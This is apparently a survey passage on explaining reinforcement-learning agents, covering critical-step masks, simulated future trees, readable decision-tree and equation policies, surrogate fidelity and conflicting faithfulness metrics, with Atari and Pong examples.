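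A mask that never replaced anything would also bring the difference to zero, so it needs an incentive to intervene. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, provide one in a simpler version of the method. They assume that random actions are never better on average than the agent's own. The masked agent then can't earn more than the original, so minimising the gap is the same as maximising the masked agent's reward. To this they add a small bonus α for every replaced action:

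R′ = R + α × (1 if the mask replaces the action, otherwise 0)

A step's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action at that step. With α = 0.001, replacing an action improves the mask's objective if it lowers the agent's score by less than about 0.001 points. In Pong, the mask would probably replace many moves made while the ball travels towards the opponent, and keep the last moves before the ball reaches the agent's paddle.

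The simplification can hide the agent's mistakes. In the earlier state where the ball is at 20, above the agent's paddle, the invented policy still moves down with probability 0.945. If the ball is about to arrive, a random move would be better. The original StateMask objective penalizes any change in the reward, even an improvement, so it discourages the mask from replacing the action at this step. The RICE version rewards the mask for replacing the bad move and then reports the step as unimportant, although it may be where the shortcut loses the point. The assumption that random actions never help rules out such states, but a developer looking for errors can't rely on that assumption.

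Steps can also substitute for each other, as features can. If the agent has two chances to get into position and needs only one, the mask can replace either move but not both, so which one it marks as critical may be arbitrary.

### Testing the critical steps

To test an explanation, both papers use a score that measures how much damage random actions do at the steps the method ranks highest. The researchers find the stretch of the game with the highest average importance, replace the actions there with random ones and measure the average change in reward, d. The score is

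fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the game. If random actions during a tenth of the game cause half the largest possible change, the score is log(0.5) − log(0.1), or about 1.61 with the natural logarithm. (Fidelity here concerns the choice of steps, not a surrogate policy's agreement with the original.)

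Cheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that StateMask scored better than existing methods. The RICE version had similar scores and took 16.8% less time to train on average. The test changes the agent's actions, so a high score is good evidence that the agent's choices in that stretch affected the result. But the test uses the same kind of random action as the training, so it mainly checks whether the mask has learned what it was trained to learn. It doesn't show what the agent should have done or which features led to its actions.

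RICE also uses the critical steps to continue training agents that have stopped improving. Each new episode begins either from the normal start or from a critical state, and the agent gets a bonus for exploring. The table shows average rewards after this extra training for different ways of choosing the states, where higher is better.

| Task | Before | States chosen at random | Chosen by StateMask | Chosen by RICE's version |
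|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.30 | 11.72 | 16.28 | 17.03 |
| Defending a computer network | −23.64 | −25.94 | −20.07 | −20.02 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 15.09 | 16.49 | 16.56 |
| Simulated hopping robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,662 | 3,664 |

In the first three tasks, choosing states by importance clearly beat choosing them at random. For the hopping robot, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Mixing in normal starts also mattered. When the driving agent resumed training only from critical states, as in StateMask's original procedure, its reward fell to 7.62.

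Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in the RICE paper that more practice at a critical step is of little use if the agent already takes the best action there. Their method also needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, and it doesn't help much if the agent has hardly ever reached the states that good play requires.

### Looking at possible futures

StateMask can identify a critical step, but it doesn't show what would have happened after a different action. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT, a program that builds a tree of possible futures to show this. Starting from the current state, SPOT samples N actions from the policy and groups identical ones. It then simulates the next state for each distinct action and repeats the process from each new state, up to a chosen depth.

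In the usual Pong state, about 97 of 100 sampled moves would be down and about 3 would be up, so the tree would branch into both futures. In about 7% of such trees, however, none of the 100 sampled moves would be up, so the tree would not show that future.

Gozlan and Goldman prove that if the policy has a single most probable action, it will almost certainly be the most frequent action in a large enough sample. They also prove that as the policy approaches equal probabilities for all k actions, the chance that the most frequently sampled action differs from the policy's preferred action approaches (k − 1)/k, or 75% with four actions.

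Both results are correct, but they provide little evidence about whether the explanation is right. SPOT already needs access to the policy, so for many agents a program could read the most probable action directly from it. Neither result concerns the accuracy of the simulated futures. SPOT simulates each action only once per state, so if the game involves chance, a branch shows only one of several possible outcomes.

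Agents that learn Q-values have no action probabilities, so SPOT computes them by applying softmax to the Q-values. Two actions with Q-values of 1.00 and 0.99 then get probabilities of 50.2% and 49.8%. The agent looks undecided in the tree, although an agent that always takes the higher-valued action would choose the first every time.

Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT on an agent that controls traffic lights at a simulated junction. The agent chooses one of four signal phases every five seconds. SPOT used 100 samples and a depth of three, so its predictions covered about 15 seconds. It compares the most likely future with the most likely alternative, using rewards, queue lengths and the agent's value estimates. It then advises a human operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

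The researchers blocked a lane with a stationary vehicle beyond the range of the agent's sensors. Ten seconds later, SPOT recommended intervening and switching to another phase, although the sensors still showed light traffic. SHAP, which explained the same decision from the current features, did not indicate a problem. About four minutes later, with the lane still blocked, SPOT recommended trusting the agent.

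This shows that a tree can provide information that feature scores leave out, but it doesn't show that SPOT detected the accident. Gozlan and Goldman say that SPOT doesn't detect the blockage directly. They also show no tree for the same moment without the blocked lane, so SPOT might have recommended intervening even without the accident. The simulator presumably contained the stationary vehicle, whereas an operator's simulator of a real junction would not include an unreported accident.

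The case study covers one junction and one kind of disruption, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether SPOT's advice helps operators make better decisions. They also propose finding critical states by looking for places where the branches lead to very different outcomes, but they haven't implemented this.

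## Can the policy itself be made readable?

The explanations so far have been separate from the policy, so any of them could describe it incorrectly. Designers can avoid this problem by having a readable policy play the game. If a decision tree chooses every move, the tests that lead to a move are the reason for it, and there is no hidden computation that this explanation could get wrong.

If the same tree is only a surrogate for a network that chooses the actions, its tests explain those choices only to the extent that the two policies agree.

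### What 95% agreement means

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, measure this agreement by fidelity, the share of states in which both policies choose the same action. A fidelity of 95% sounds high, but agents make many decisions. If disagreements were independent from step to step, an episode of 200 steps would contain ten of them on average, and the probability of an episode without any would be

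0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035

or about 0.004%. With a fidelity of 99%, it would still be only 13%. Real disagreements probably cluster, because a surrogate that misjudges a situation will often misjudge it again at the next step. More episodes would then be free of disagreements, but the others would contain long stretches in which the surrogate describes a different policy.

Agreement between policies is harder to measure when they choose actions at random. In the usual Pong state, the invented policy moves down with probability 0.974, so two exact copies that sampled their actions independently would agree only 95% of the time (0.974² + 0.026²). Comparing the policies' most likely actions avoids this problem.

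A rule can agree perfectly with a policy and still misstate the policy's reasons. In the 1,000 recorded Pong states used earlier, the rule "down when the ball is below and approaching, otherwise up" always matches the invented policy's more likely action, so its fidelity there is 100%. But the rule depends on the ball's direction, which the policy doesn't receive as an input.

### From objects to a tree

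Delfosse and colleagues found the real Pong shortcut with SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which pass every decision through named quantities. They build such an agent in four steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects in recent frames with their positions, sizes and colours. In the experiments, OCAtari supplied this list.
2. Fixed functions compute relational features, such as the distance between two objects along each axis or an object's velocity.
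3. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns to play from these features.
4. An algorithm called VIPER turns the network into a decision tree, which then chooses the actions.

VIPER runs the tree as the policy, records the action the network would have chosen in each state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the training data and fits the tree again. Researchers call this general procedure DAgger. VIPER also gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters more.

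The tree therefore starts out as a surrogate for the small network. Once it plays in the network's place, a disagreement between the two can affect how well the agent plays, but it no longer makes the explanation wrong.

The trees depend on the relational features more than the networks do. When Delfosse and colleagues left these features out, the trees did worse in six of nine games, but the networks did noticeably worse in only one. A network can compute the gap between ball and paddle from their positions, whereas an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time. Suppose a tree has to decide whether the ball is below the paddle using only their two heights. It could use 15 tests to divide a paddle range of 160 pixels into 16 bands of 10 pixels, and 16 more to compare the ball with the middle of each band. Even with these 31 tests, it would sometimes be wrong when the heights are less than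 5 pixels apart. If the gap is a feature, the tree needs only one test.

The table gives average scores over three training runs. For the guided agents, people removed features they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Deep agent (from pixels) | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 160.7 |
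| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The guided agent's score in Boxing contradicts Delfosse and colleagues' conclusion that SCoBots perform at least as well as deep agents on every game. The deep agents were also a weak baseline. On an older version of the software, where the game never randomly repeats the agent's previous action, deep agents with the same amount of training scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. There are no SCoBot scores for that version. The scores in the table are probably those of the trees, as in the paper's main chart, but Delfosse and colleagues don't say so.

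### The hidden enemy

In Pong, the unguided SCoBot's tree chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the enemy paddle follows the ball closely, with a 99.6% correlation between their heights over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers, which may make the enemy paddle a more reliable guide.

To test this reading, they made the enemy invisible but left it playing. SCoBots and deep agents that had won easily in the normal game both dropped to about the level of random play. The deep agents' importance maps had not revealed this weakness, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect from a sensible player.

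The maps correctly showed that the enemy mattered, but they only marked objects, so a viewer could easily assume that the agent watched the ball to meet it and the enemy to shoot past it. The tree showed the relation that the agent used, which was specific enough for a viewer to see that it looked wrong. Because the tree was not the deep agents' policy, it could not establish that they had the same weakness, but it did suggest what to test.

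Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the enemy from the object list. The resulting SCoBot played well whether the enemy was visible or hidden. It scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, so the agent had never needed the shortcut. But deleting a term from a finished policy may not be enough. Without its enemy term, the invented policy would move down with a probability of only 0.599 in the usual state. It would follow the ball, but unreliably, until further training increased the ball's coefficient.

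Other faults required changing the reward. In Kangaroo, agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earned more points than climbing up to rescue the young kangaroo. When they were also rewarded for moving towards the young kangaroo, the guided agents completed the level. In Skiing, a reward for being close to the flags produced an agent that stopped between them, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for speed. People can notice these faults by watching the agents play, unlike the fault in the Pong agents.

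### Equations and their interpreter

A policy can also take the form of equations. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIGHT, which learns both the objects' coordinates and a formula that uses them. Existing vision models first locate the objects in about 10,000 frames of each game, and a smaller network learns to predict their positions. An "equation learner" then combines the coordinates by adding, multiplying, squaring and cubing.

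A second, ordinary neural policy plays the game during training, because it explores better than the equations do. The equations learn to imitate it, and everything improves together:

total loss = playing loss + imitation loss + 0.001 × penalty for long equations + 2 × error in the objects' positions, sizes and presence

The result for Pong fits on a few lines. For example, the score that goes into the softmax for moving up is

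score(up) = −1.1·t₁ + 0.15·t₂ − 0.21·t₃ − 0.041·t₄

where t₂ is 1, t₁ is the square of a weighted sum of coordinates from the last four frames, and t₃ and t₄ are cubes of such sums. In t₃, the opponent's heights have coefficients of up to 0.31, while those of the ball don't exceed 0.013. The ball doesn't appear in t₄ at all. This policy therefore also seems to depend heavily on the opponent, and Luo and colleagues conclude that it exploits the opponent's fixed behaviour.

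Seeing this takes some effort because the policy has about 60 coefficients, so Luo and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, describe the equations. When they supplied only the formulas, it produced empty remarks about the policy being complex. They got better results by naming the variables, explaining the game, and asking for the analysis in steps, first from coordinates to the terms t₁ to t₄, then from those terms to actions. To explain a single move, they also supplied the current coordinates and the gradient of the chosen action's log probability with respect to each coordinate.

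In explaining one move up, GPT-4 correctly notes that the gradients for the opponent's position are roughly a hundred times larger than those for the ball. But two of the three reasons in its conclusion are about the ball, reflecting what a sensible Pong player would do rather than the gradients it has just described. The explanation also gets the direction of the agent's own movement wrong, which Luo and colleagues attribute to fluctuations in the predicted coordinates. They leave a quantitative evaluation of the explanations to future work.

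An exact formula can also mislead because its variables may not mean what their names suggest, as with GRAIL's mislearned predicates. For the objects that the equations use, the average error in position was 1.3% of the screen in Pong but 14.8% in Freeway.

### When the better imitator plays worse

INSIGHT's equations are learned from a network and then replace it. Qian and colleagues instead used their method, ReShap, to build surrogates for networks that were already trained. They recorded 1,000 episodes per agent and fitted decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression to the states and actions. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and selects the action with the highest sum. Linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the number of an action.

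The table shows the return each surrogate earned when it played, as a percentage of the original agent's return. PPO, DQN and A2C are the methods used to train the originals.

| Game and original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
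| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. If the evidence is divided between actions 3 and 9, linear regression may choose action 6, which could be an unrelated move. The table omits the A2C agents for the two Atari games because they took the same action in every state. A surrogate can match such an agent perfectly by always predicting that action, so the match is uninformative.

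The last row shows that higher fidelity doesn't guarantee a higher return. The tree agreed with the DQN agent in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in only 73.0%, yet the tree earned less than half of the agent's return and logistic regression nearly twice as much. Some disagreements affect the return far more than others. Small errors can also lead a surrogate into states that the original agent never visited and that the surrogate wasn't trained on. ReShap doesn't use DAgger, which might have reduced this problem.

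Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, which makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network. But a surrogate that earns twice the network's return is a different policy, so its rules would give a misleading explanation of why the network plays badly.

The trees are also less readable than they look. Qian and colleagues drew them only to a depth of three tests but measured the return and fidelity of the full trees. In the Atari games, the tests apply to 16 unnamed features that a network extracted from the image. One explanation for Ms. Pac-Man is that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. In a study of such a tree, fifty people were asked to work out what the tree would do. Success would show that people can follow the tests, but not that the network acts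 for similar reasons.

### Rules for continuous control

Many agents choose an amount, such as how hard to accelerate, and then exact agreement is the wrong standard. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, measure fidelity by the mean squared difference between the surrogate's action and the original's. Their surrogate is a tree whose tests can combine several features. One such test would capture the invented Pong policy's more likely action in every state:

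0.1 × ball + 0.9 × enemy paddle − own paddle > 0

ORCAID starts from states that the original policy visits, groups similar ones, and adds some noise so that the surrogate also learns about nearby states. It then splits the states into two groups, choosing the test that lets a linear formula best predict the action in each group, and repeats this within each group. Finally, it merges neighbouring groups that can share a formula, and improves the result with DAgger.

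In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed in a valley before it can climb out. Two rules for setting the car's acceleration performed as well as the original network. The acceleration is either 0.8x + 0.4 or 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, depending on where the position x and velocity v lie relative to three boundaries. The complete policy has a size of 16 by the researchers' measure, which counts coefficients and conditions.

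Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's surrogates generally matched or exceeded the returns of the alternatives. Ordinary trees sometimes failed to reach 75% of the original policy's return. Cubist, an older rule-learning program, came close to ORCAID but needed larger models. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a smaller error didn't always mean a higher return, because small deviations add up over an episode.

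A surrogate can be useful even if it is crude. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored some of a surrogate's rules, for example by reversing the sign of a joint's angle, and made the original policy follow the mirrored rules where they applied. If the return increased, the original policy had probably failed to learn a symmetry of the task. In one set of tests on a simulated swimmer, the return increased in all nine runs, by up to 2.5%. In two of those runs, a surrogate with only two regions was enough.

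They judged readability by model size and the ratings of six language models, and left a study with people for later. People might rate it lower than the language models did. In one region of the swimmer's policy, for example, the formula for just one of its two motors combines seven features.

### Putting a decision path into words

A language model can turn such tests into ordinary sentences, but it may add claims the tests don't support. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by giving the model only a small part of a surrogate, a decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour with DAgger. They find the tree's path of tests that leads to the current action, write it out with templates, and add it to a prompt that describes the game and contains example explanations.

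Their main test was a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the true reasons for each move. One strategy was to explore every room before clearing rubble, and another was to clear rubble as soon as the agents found it. If the path tests only for unexplored rooms even though rubble is in view, the language model can infer that the agent is exploring.

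The most revealing states were those in which both strategies lead to the same move. For exploring agents, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of these states when given the decision path, but in none when given examples of the agent's behaviour instead, or no information about its behaviour. But for agents that cleared rubble at once, it was right 70% of the time even without any information about their behaviour. GPT-4 apparently defaulted to the answer that a rescue agent would clear rubble at once, which was correct for these agents but not for the exploring ones. These percentages come from only 20 states each, but the difference between 90% and zero is hard to attribute to chance.

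Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the path-based explanations as with none. This would raise the accuracy of someone who is otherwise right half the time to 80%. The effect did not differ significantly from that of explanations by a human expert.

The odds were 14 times as high as with explanations based on examples of behaviour, and 18 times as high as with the decision path in template form. Since both ratios are well above four, these two kinds of explanation may have been worse than none. The template contained the same tests as the successful explanations, so participants seem to have benefited from the language model's inference about what the agent was trying to do.

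Decision paths also led to far fewer false statements than the other two kinds of prompt. Examples of behaviour sometimes produced more false statements than no information, perhaps because GPT-4 was more cautious when it knew less. Participants could not reliably pick out the false statements. They also didn't significantly prefer path-based explanations to example-based ones, even though they predicted much better with the path-based ones. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it might fit another strategy. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers have to prevent false statements and can't rely on readers to catch them.

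With a trained network, errors could arise in the text's description of the tree or in the tree's representation of the network. Checking the sentences against the decision path would reveal only errors in the text.

### Does readability cost performance?

Luo and colleagues' comparison suggests that whether a readable policy plays worse than a network, as many researchers expect, depends on how the policy is trained. NUDGE, an earlier agent, chooses actions using logical rules.

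| Game | Network from pixels | Network from coordinates | Equations (INSIGHT) | Logical rules (NUDGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.8 | 20.9 | −7.2 |
| BeamRider | 3,868 | 1,614 | 3,828 | – |
| Enduro | 677 | 934 | 844 | 2.4 |
| Qbert | 17,879 | 13,269 | 16,979 | – |
| Space Invaders | 1,185 | 718 | 1,233 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 1,805 | 1,411 | 2,666 | 0 |
| Breakout | 260 | 357 | 410 | 3.4 |
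| Freeway | 28.7 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 21.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,737 | 2,257 | 3,043 | – |

NUDGE did badly, but Luo and colleagues had to adapt rule templates from a different game, so its scores may understate what logical rules can do. INSIGHT roughly matched the network that learned from pixels. It also beat the network that learned from coordinates in eight of the nine games, even though a network is more flexible than INSIGHT's equations. This is probably because the equations had a teacher that could use richer information, which suggests that a good policy can be short and still be hard to find by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that networks often do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. INSIGHT's coordinates may also carry some information besides positions, since training adjusts them to increase the reward.

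A more serious objection is that a policy can consist entirely of readable parts and still be too large to read. A full decision tree with ten levels of tests has 1,024 end points. A reader can still explain any single action by following ten tests, but the tree is too large to show when the agent takes that action in general.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, keep the rules few by letting them choose among skills, such as fighting or surfacing, while neural networks carry the skills out. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, the rules of their agent, NEXUS, are:

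- Surface if oxygen is low or all divers are on board.
- Otherwise, fight if an enemy is close.
- Otherwise, rescue a diver if one is available.
- Otherwise, fight.

For NEXUS, a language model drafted the rules and the reward for each skill from the game's manual, and people checked and corrected the drafts. NEXUS has 4 rules with 4 predicates and needs 3 checks per decision on average, while NUDGE has 16 rules with 46 predicates and needs about 24. In Seaquest, NEXUS earned higher returns and rescued more divers than the purely neural agents it was compared with. Because the rules themselves determine which skill is used, there is no surrogate whose fidelity needs measuring. A more flexible version lets several rules apply at once and uses a learned value estimate to make the final choice, so its rules explain only which skills were allowed.

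The size comparison leaves out the neural skills. Emunds and colleagues claim only to explain why the agent selects a skill and what that skill was trained to achieve. In Pong, such an agent might have the rule "when the ball is approaching, use the skill for returning it". The rule would be short and correct, but it wouldn't show whether the skill works by copying the enemy paddle.

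## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

To test whether a trained network works by copying the enemy paddle, researchers can check what that explanation predicts. If the enemy paddle drove the move, changing the paddle should change the move, and changing an irrelevant feature should not. There are several ways to score explanations on this test, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

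### Removing what the explanation names

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to explanations that name a set of features, R. DeYoung and colleagues proposed both in 2020 for programs that classify text. If s is the score to explain, such as P(down), then

comprehensiveness = s(all features) − s(all features except R)

sufficiency = s(all features) − s(only R)

High comprehensiveness is a good sign, because removing the cause of a decision should weaken the decision. A lower sufficiency score is better, because the cause alone should nearly reproduce the decision.

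In the usual Pong state, P(down) is 0.974. As before, removing an object means placing it level with the agent's paddle. Other replacement values could change the result.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Enemy paddle | 0.38 | 0.01 |

Both measures favour the enemy paddle, but they could hardly have disagreed because there are only two objects. Removing one is the same as keeping the other, so both measures use the same two numbers.

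Faithfulness measures can conflict even with only three features. Suppose another agent moves down with probability 0.6 if the ball, the enemy paddle, or both are below its own paddle, plus 0.3 if the ball is approaching. All three conditions hold, so the probability is 0.9.

| Explanation | P(down) without it | P(down) with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is below | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
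| The ball is approaching | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Comprehensiveness now favours "the ball is approaching" and sufficiency favours "the ball is below". Both results are correct. The ball's position supports most of the decision, so it scores higher on sufficiency. Its direction contributes less, but removing it changes the decision more because another feature can substitute for position and none can substitute for direction.

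### Rankings and predicted changes

Insertion and deletion curves test a ranking of all d features. For an insertion curve, the investigator starts with every feature hidden, reveals them from most to least important, and records the score after each step:

area under the insertion curve = (1/d) × Σ s(only the i highest-ranked features), for i = 1 to d

A good ranking makes the score rise early, so a larger area is better. In Pong, revealing the enemy paddle first gives (0.962 + 0.974)/2 = 0.968, while revealing the ball first gives (0.599 + 0.974)/2 = 0.787. For a deletion curve, the most important features are usually hidden first, and a smaller area is better.

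Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that the insertion and deletion curves contain the same information if both hide features in the same way and deletion starts from the bottom of the ranking. When deletion starts from the top, a feature that has a substitute among the other features can do well on insertion and badly on deletion. Møller and colleagues also train a network to produce rankings that maximise the area directly. This is reasonable if one trusts the curve, but a large area is then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. That evidence has to come from other tests, and the paper reports several.

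Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, is for explanations that give each feature a number φ_i:

infidelity = average of [Σ φ_i × I_i − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here, *I* lists how far the investigator moves each feature. The sum is the drop in score the explanation predicts, and the second term is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better.

The result depends on the size of the changes. In the usual Pong state, the enemy paddle's gradient is 0.0045 per unit, but its average effect over the 18 units between the two paddles is 0.0209 per unit.

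| Upward move of the enemy paddle | Actual drop in P(down) | Drop predicted from the gradient | Drop predicted from the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.0049 | 0.0045 | 0.0209 |
| 18 units | 0.376 | 0.081 | 0.376 |

In general, the gradient does better for small changes and the average effect does better for large ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the formula for the scores with the lowest possible infidelity, which amount to an average slope over whichever changes the investigator chose.

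The same survey describes remove-and-retrain, in which researchers train a new network without the highest-ranked features and check whether it does worse than one trained without randomly chosen features. Retraining ensures that a drop in performance doesn't come from unfamiliar inputs. But the test is a poor guide to one agent's reasons, because it only shows whether an agent could learn to do without a feature. Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agent played just as well after they retrained it without the enemy paddle, so the paddle would count as unimportant under this test, even though the original agent had relied on it.

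### Randomising the network

Another check changes the network instead of the input. If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone overwrites the learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in 2018. They randomised the layers one after another, starting with the output layer, and compared each new saliency map with the original.

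In the results collected in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, plain gradients and integrated gradients passed, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they travel back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that its maps partly reconstruct the image, much as an edge detector would.

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) disputed this for game-playing agents. In Breakout and Seaquest, guided backpropagation produced the best and most stable maps. For one agent, its maps for the value estimate looked chaotic, which helped the researchers find two programming errors even though the agent was scoring more than 3,000 points. This suggests that the maps do depend on the weights to some extent. However, the researchers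 judged the maps by eye, and a map that traces the edges of submarines and divers will look sensible in a game where most visible objects matter.

A program can pass the check and still give wrong explanations. Suppose we swap the two coefficients of the invented Pong policy, so that it mostly follows the ball. A program that always answers "ball" fails the check because it gives the same explanation for both policies. But one that always names the object with the smaller coefficient passes because its answer changes, even though it is wrong both times.

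### The first benchmark on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, combined the randomisation check with insertion curves. They trained agents on four games with DQN, which learns Q-values, and compared five kinds of saliency map:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square of the image at a time, usually with black.
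- Noise Sensitivity is Greydanus and colleagues' method, which blurs one spot at a time.
- SARFA is Puri and colleagues' method, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action.
- RISE hides many random parts of the image and averages the results for each pixel.
- LIME divides the image into patches, hides different combinations and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. Huber and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the image.

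Most methods passed the randomisation check, but Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which influences the decision most directly. The problem was the method's formula, which adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. Replacing the blur with black made almost no difference, but using only the chosen action's output made the maps depend much more on that layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' objection to scores that combine all actions.

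For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues covered the whole image and then revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, in the order given by the map. They ran four versions of the test on 1,000 states per game, covering pixels with either black or random noise and tracking either the chosen action's Q-value or its advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state. The table shows the best method in each version and its average area, with the figure for a random map in brackets.

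| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Random map 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | Random map 0.89 |

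No method was best overall, and in two cases a random map beat all of them. Results also varied greatly between states. Occlusion's result of 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, has a standard deviation of 3.2.

Much of the ranking depended on how the test covered pixels. When Huber and colleagues switched Occlusion from black squares to grey ones, its Q-value result in Ms. Pac-Man on the test that covered pixels with noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98, the best of any method. Its results on the test that used black fell to about the level of a random map. Poor settings alone don't explain the disagreements, because the researchers had chosen each method's settings by how well it did on this kind of test.

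### Named features, and further disagreement

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended such comparisons to agents that receive named features, testing seven methods on four games. The masking test sets features to zero and counts how often the agent's action stays the same. The nudging test adds a little random noise and measures how much the network's output changes. The table gives averages over different numbers of features.

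| Game and method | Same action, important features masked (low is better) | Same action, unimportant features masked (high is better) | Change, important features nudged (high is better) | Change, unimportant features nudged (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| Lunar Lander, TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |
| Cart Pole, TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
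| Cart Pole, GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues designed, scored best of the seven methods in both games when faithfulness was measured by masking features. When it was measured by nudging features, TabularSHAP scored worse than the other method shown for each game. In Cart Pole, nudging the features it ranked as important changed the output less than nudging those it ranked as unimportant.

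Xiong and colleagues blame the nudges, whose effects they consider imprecise. That may be part of the reason, but TabularSHAP computes Shapley values for a surrogate made of decision trees, not for the network. A surrogate can learn which features decide the action without learning how the network's outputs respond to small changes.

### Why the criteria conflict

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that most conflicts between faithfulness criteria are not measurement errors. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They then rewrite eight criteria in a common form that requires three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

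The eight criteria fall into three groups. Some, like infidelity, require the explanation's numbers to match the observed changes. Others, like comprehensiveness, require the output to depend on the named features. The rest, including sufficiency and insertion curves, require either the named features to support the output on their own or the output to stay the same when the other features change.

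The measures conflict because explanations rarely make clear whether a feature was necessary or sufficient for the decision. "Because of the ball" could mean that the agent would have acted differently without the ball, or that the ball alone was reason enough. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that explanations must be faithful, but that this requirement is incomplete until the explanation's purpose is specified. They recommend justifying the choice of criterion for the intended use and reporting that justification with the result.

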